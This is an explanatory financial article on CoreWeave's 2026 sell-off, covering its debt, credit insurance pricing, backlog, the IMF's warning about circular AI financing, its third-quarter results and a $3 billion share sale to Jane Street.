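Meta's shares rose 8.8% because the news eased investors' fear that Meta would be stuck with its non-cancelable commitments if its AI products failed. Those commitments totaled $349.3 billion at the end of June. By comparison, an 8.8% rise would be worth about $135 billion at Meta's April market value. The same news was bad for CoreWeave because one way Meta can reduce its risk is by taking some of CoreWeave's customers.

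### The October sell-off

CoreWeave's shares fell about 15.5% on 14 October, their worst day since February, according to *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026). They were down another 6% before the market opened the next morning, Reuters reported in *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). The shares lost more than 40% over the month.

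The bonds fell too, including the notes due in 2031 that CoreWeave announced on the same morning as the Meta deal. Those notes pay 9.75% interest, and by 15 October their yield had passed 16%. At that yield, notes with about four and a half years left are priced at roughly 80 cents on the dollar, so a buyer who paid full price in April was down about a fifth.

The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to around 1,000 basis points, or about $1 million a year for $10 million of debt. Reuters wrote that this implied a nearly 63% chance of default within five years, up from about 30% a year earlier.

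The 63% depends on an assumption about how much lenders would get back after a default. In a simple version of the calculation,

chance of default within five years = 1 − e^(−5*s*/(1 − *R*))

where *s* is the yearly price of the insurance (here 0.10) and *R* is the share of their money that lenders would recover.

| Share recovered after a default | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|
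| 50% | 63% |
| 40% | 57% |
| 20% | 46% |
| 0% | 39% |

Reuters's figure is close to the top row. But holders of CoreWeave's unsecured notes rank behind the lenders who have claims on its chips and contracts, so they might recover much less than half of what they are owed. The same insurance price would then imply a lower chance of default. Sellers of insurance also charge extra because defaults tend to happen when the rest of their portfolio is doing badly. The real probability was therefore probably lower than 63%, though even 39% would be alarming for a company with around $50 billion of debt.

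### Why growing orders didn't help

Lower bond prices make new borrowing more expensive for CoreWeave, though it still pays the same 9.75% on the notes it has already sold. In August it raised its forecast for capital spending in 2026 to $35–39 billion, while analysts expected revenue of nearly $13 billion. Because it is investing almost three times its revenue, it needs to keep borrowing and can't wait a year or two for interest rates to improve.

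New orders increase this need. CoreWeave's backlog rose by $28.5 billion in the third quarter even after it earned $3.66 billion of revenue, so customers must have added about $32 billion of orders. At the ratio used above for the Meta contract, about $10 billion of equipment for $21 billion of revenue, CoreWeave would need roughly $15 billion of equipment to fill them. New orders would not reassure investors who already doubted whether CoreWeave could pay for the equipment it had promised.

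The backlog is also worth much less to lenders than its size suggests, because running costs and equipment would use up much of it. In September, the $132.5 billion backlog was nearly three times CoreWeave's debt. If running costs take 40% of it, about $80 billion is left, and equipment for contracts of that size would cost about $63 billion. The remaining $16 billion or so would cover about five years of interest at the rate CoreWeave was paying in the third quarter. If running costs take 28%, about $32 billion would remain after equipment, and CoreWeave would be fine. By this rough arithmetic, the backlog gives lenders some protection but doesn't guarantee repayment, and the interest rate matters a great deal.

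Intrator answered that CoreWeave spends money only after a customer has committed to a contract, so its lenders have something concrete to rely on. This is a good argument for lenders whose loans have a claim on a particular contract, but a weaker one for the investors who were selling in October. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, read seven of the company's loan agreements and found that the cash from each deal repays that deal's own loan first. The parent company has to pay the interest on the unsecured notes, the money it owes suppliers, and the part of each project that the loan doesn't cover.

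CoreWeave also has debt falling due in 2027. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that between 43% and 62% of the principal due that year lies outside those loans. John Atkins, who covers corporate bonds at PitchBook, told Phillips and Peck that investors were "taking a dim view" of speculative borrowing that companies would have to refinance at punishing rates.

Debt also magnifies changes in the share price. Trend put CoreWeave's market value at $27 billion in early November, so it was probably around $45 billion before the October fall. Adding about $47 billion of debt makes the whole business worth about $92 billion at the start of October. If investors then cut that valuation by $18 billion, or about 20%, the shares of a similar company without debt would also fall by about 20%. But CoreWeave's lenders have to be repaid in full before shareholders get anything, so in this simplified picture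 the whole $18 billion comes out of the $45 billion, and the shares fall by 40%.

### What set it off?

Phillips and Peck found it hard to identify one cause for the selling on 14 October. Early that day, the government published September inflation figures, which were higher than economists had expected, partly because of oil prices after the Iran war. The yield on 10-year US government bonds briefly jumped above 5.30%. When government bonds yield that much, investors want higher returns from everyone else, and the effect is usually largest for riskier companies.

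Higher rates can't be the whole explanation. Long-term government yields had reversed their rise by the end of the day, apparently because nervous investors moved money into government bonds, but CoreWeave's shares and bonds did not recover. Its bonds had already been falling the day before the inflation figures came out, and shares in chip companies had fallen for six sessions in a row. Several companies had postponed stock market listings, including Firmus, an Australian data center operator backed by Nvidia.

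Intrator wrote to his staff that day that there would be times when the market "misunderstands and acts irrationally". Some of the selling may well have been panic, but the worry behind it was reasonable. CoreWeave's plans depended on continued borrowing, and if enough lenders expect others to stop lending, each has good reason to stop too. A falling share price reinforces this loop by reducing how much a company can raise by selling shares and by making its bonds riskier.

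### The IMF's warning

On 13 October, the day before the worst of the fall, the International Monetary Fund named three growing risks to the financial system: an AI-driven market correction, rising government bond yields and cyberattacks. The first two occurred on a small scale the next day.

The IMF examined 14 deals made since 2023 in which companies invested in AI firms in exchange for promises of future business. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) reports that the deals involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, against $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments.

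*IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about $320 billion of the $650 billion in debt sits with the firms that received the investments. Including equity, those firms got about $620 billion, or 44% of what they have promised to spend. They will have to find the other $780 billion from customers or new investors. A handful of firms account for most of the financing and most of the promised spending.

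The IMF calls the danger "wrong-way risk", meaning that an investor's losses come at the same time. For example, a cloud company might invest $10 billion in an AI lab that orders $50 billion of computing from it. If the lab gets into trouble, the cloud company loses the orders, as an ordinary supplier would, but its stake also loses value. It may also still owe money it borrowed to build the data centers.

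Meta's order doesn't have this structure, since Meta pays for it with advertising money. CoreWeave is closer to what the IMF was describing, because Nvidia is both a shareholder and its main supplier, and OpenAI is one of its customers. The IMF also singled out neoclouds as possible weak points because they have more debt and lower profits than the hyperscalers. The October sell-off fits that warning, although no large customer had failed to pay. CoreWeave's lenders had become nervous while its customers were still ordering.

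The hyperscalers now issue about 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024, so CoreWeave has to compete for lenders with much safer companies in the same industry.

### From CoreWeave to the rest of the market

CoreWeave's troubles helped set off a wider loss of confidence in AI shares, according to trend. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections on 3 November made it worse because investors feared stricter rules for building data centers. Bloomberg also reported that Microsoft was supervising some neocloud projects more closely so it could focus on its own capacity. This was bad news for CoreWeave because Microsoft had been its largest customer in 2025.

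A falling market probably explains only part of CoreWeave's loss. Suppose the Nasdaq fell 7% in October. With a beta of 3, CoreWeave would be expected to fall about 21%, roughly half of what it lost that month. The rest would be specific to CoreWeave and companies like it. If fear about CoreWeave helped push the market down, this method overstates the market's share of the loss.

### The third-quarter results

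CoreWeave's results, published on 10 November, were good on revenue, which investors had least reason to doubt. Revenue rose 168% from a year earlier to $3.66 billion, above the $3.55 billion that analysts expected. The company also raised its 2026 revenue forecast from $12.4–13.2 billion to $13.0–13.3 billion. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) gives the main figures, and the second-quarter column comes from Fortune.

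| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.37 billion | $2.58 billion | $3.66 billion |
| Backlog at the end of the quarter | | $104 billion | $132.5 billion |
| Interest | $310 million | $640 million | $846 million |
| Interest as a share of revenue | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| Net loss | $110 million | $626 million | $709 million |

CoreWeave's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026) quoted Intrator in August calling the second quarter an "important inflection point" at which the company's scale was starting to improve its margins. The third-quarter results give his claim some support. CoreWeave made an operating profit of $207 million and raised its full-year forecast for adjusted operating income, which excludes share-based pay, to about $1.3 billion.

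Interest was four times operating profit. It also took the same share of revenue as a year before, although revenue had almost tripled. CoreWeave borrows to grow, so its interest bill has kept pace with sales. Interest can fall as a share of revenue only if the company grows more slowly, borrows at lower rates or gets its customers to pay for the machines.

CoreWeave's plan for the next year relies mostly on the last of these. It expected to collect about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months, close to one quarter's capex. Customers had prepaid on 70% of its deals in 2026, and some had paid the full contract value upfront, according to earnings-call remarks quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. Loans tied to contracts would cover 70–100% of equipment costs. If capex stayed near $38 billion a year, CoreWeave would have to find up to $11 billion a year elsewhere, and the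 $9 billion would cover most of that for one year.

Prepayments are also better evidence of demand than a promise to pay later. A customer that pays upfront becomes something like a lender to CoreWeave, and may lose money if CoreWeave fails before delivering. Some customers may have agreed to prepay in return for a lower price, and they had already signed these contracts, perhaps before October. Even so, companies don't usually advance billions of dollars for machines they think they can rent more cheaply next year. The drawback for CoreWeave is that cash it receives and spends in 2026 won't be there to pay interest in 2029, when the customer is still using the machines.

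CoreWeave also planned to stop selling expensive notes. Intrator said the company didn't need to borrow in the unsecured debt market at current yields. Nitin Agrawal, the finance chief, said it didn't intend to issue more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 unless yields fell. It was instead preparing a loan tied to customer contracts. It expected the loan to get an investment-grade rating and cost 7–7.5%, about half the yield on its notes.

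That is still more than a percentage point above the March loan, which cost about 6%. In the simplified model of the Meta contract, CoreWeave breaks even at 7%. Having a good customer helped CoreWeave keep borrowing but didn't protect it from the rise in rates.

The shares rose more than 5% in late trading after the results, according to Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*, while trend reported more than 7%. The gain was small next to the 40% that the shares had lost. Revenue had beaten expectations by only 3%, and the loss per share was worse than analysts had forecast, so investors were probably relieved by the funding plan and the higher forecasts.

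Analysts disagreed about how much had changed. Truist, an investment bank, thought the fears about financing were exaggerated, because higher prices and growing prepayments make neoclouds less dependent on outside money. One analyst whom Dina quotes called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business".

Cape Fear Advisors objects that the parent company planned to stop selling unsecured debt, which it had relied on in 2026 to pay the interest on its notes and its share of each project's costs. In the third quarter alone, it had raised about $4.2 billion from convertible notes. According to Wheatley, Intrator expected hardware partners such as Nvidia to supply part of the money for 2027. That would solve the immediate problem but make CoreWeave more dependent on Nvidia, which is already a shareholder and its main supplier.

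### Selling shares in December

CoreWeave's shares recovered to $56.93 and then fell 16% by early December, according to *CoreWeave-Aktie* (2026). That left them at about 52% of their closing price on 9 April.

On 7 December CoreWeave found part of the money it still needed. The trading firm Jane Street was buying $3 billion of CoreWeave shares and warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price) at $60 each, according to *CoreWeave says it has funded its AI cloud contracts through 2027* (Stanciuc, 2026). CoreWeave said it had now funded its existing contracts through 2027. That deals with the most urgent fear from October, but any new orders will need new money.

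The $60 price was above the shares' close of about $48 the previous Friday, but it also covered warrants, so Jane Street was paying less than $60 for the shares themselves. CoreWeave's shares initially fell 5.5% on the news.

Borrowing $3 billion at 16% would have cost CoreWeave $480 million a year in interest. Selling shares avoids that interest but reduces existing owners' stakes in the company. If each $60 buys one share and a warrant, CoreWeave is issuing 50 million new shares, equal to about 9% of the roughly 558 million it had in the third quarter, and will issue more if Jane Street exercises the warrants. At the 9 April price of $92, it could have raised the same amount by selling 33 million shares.
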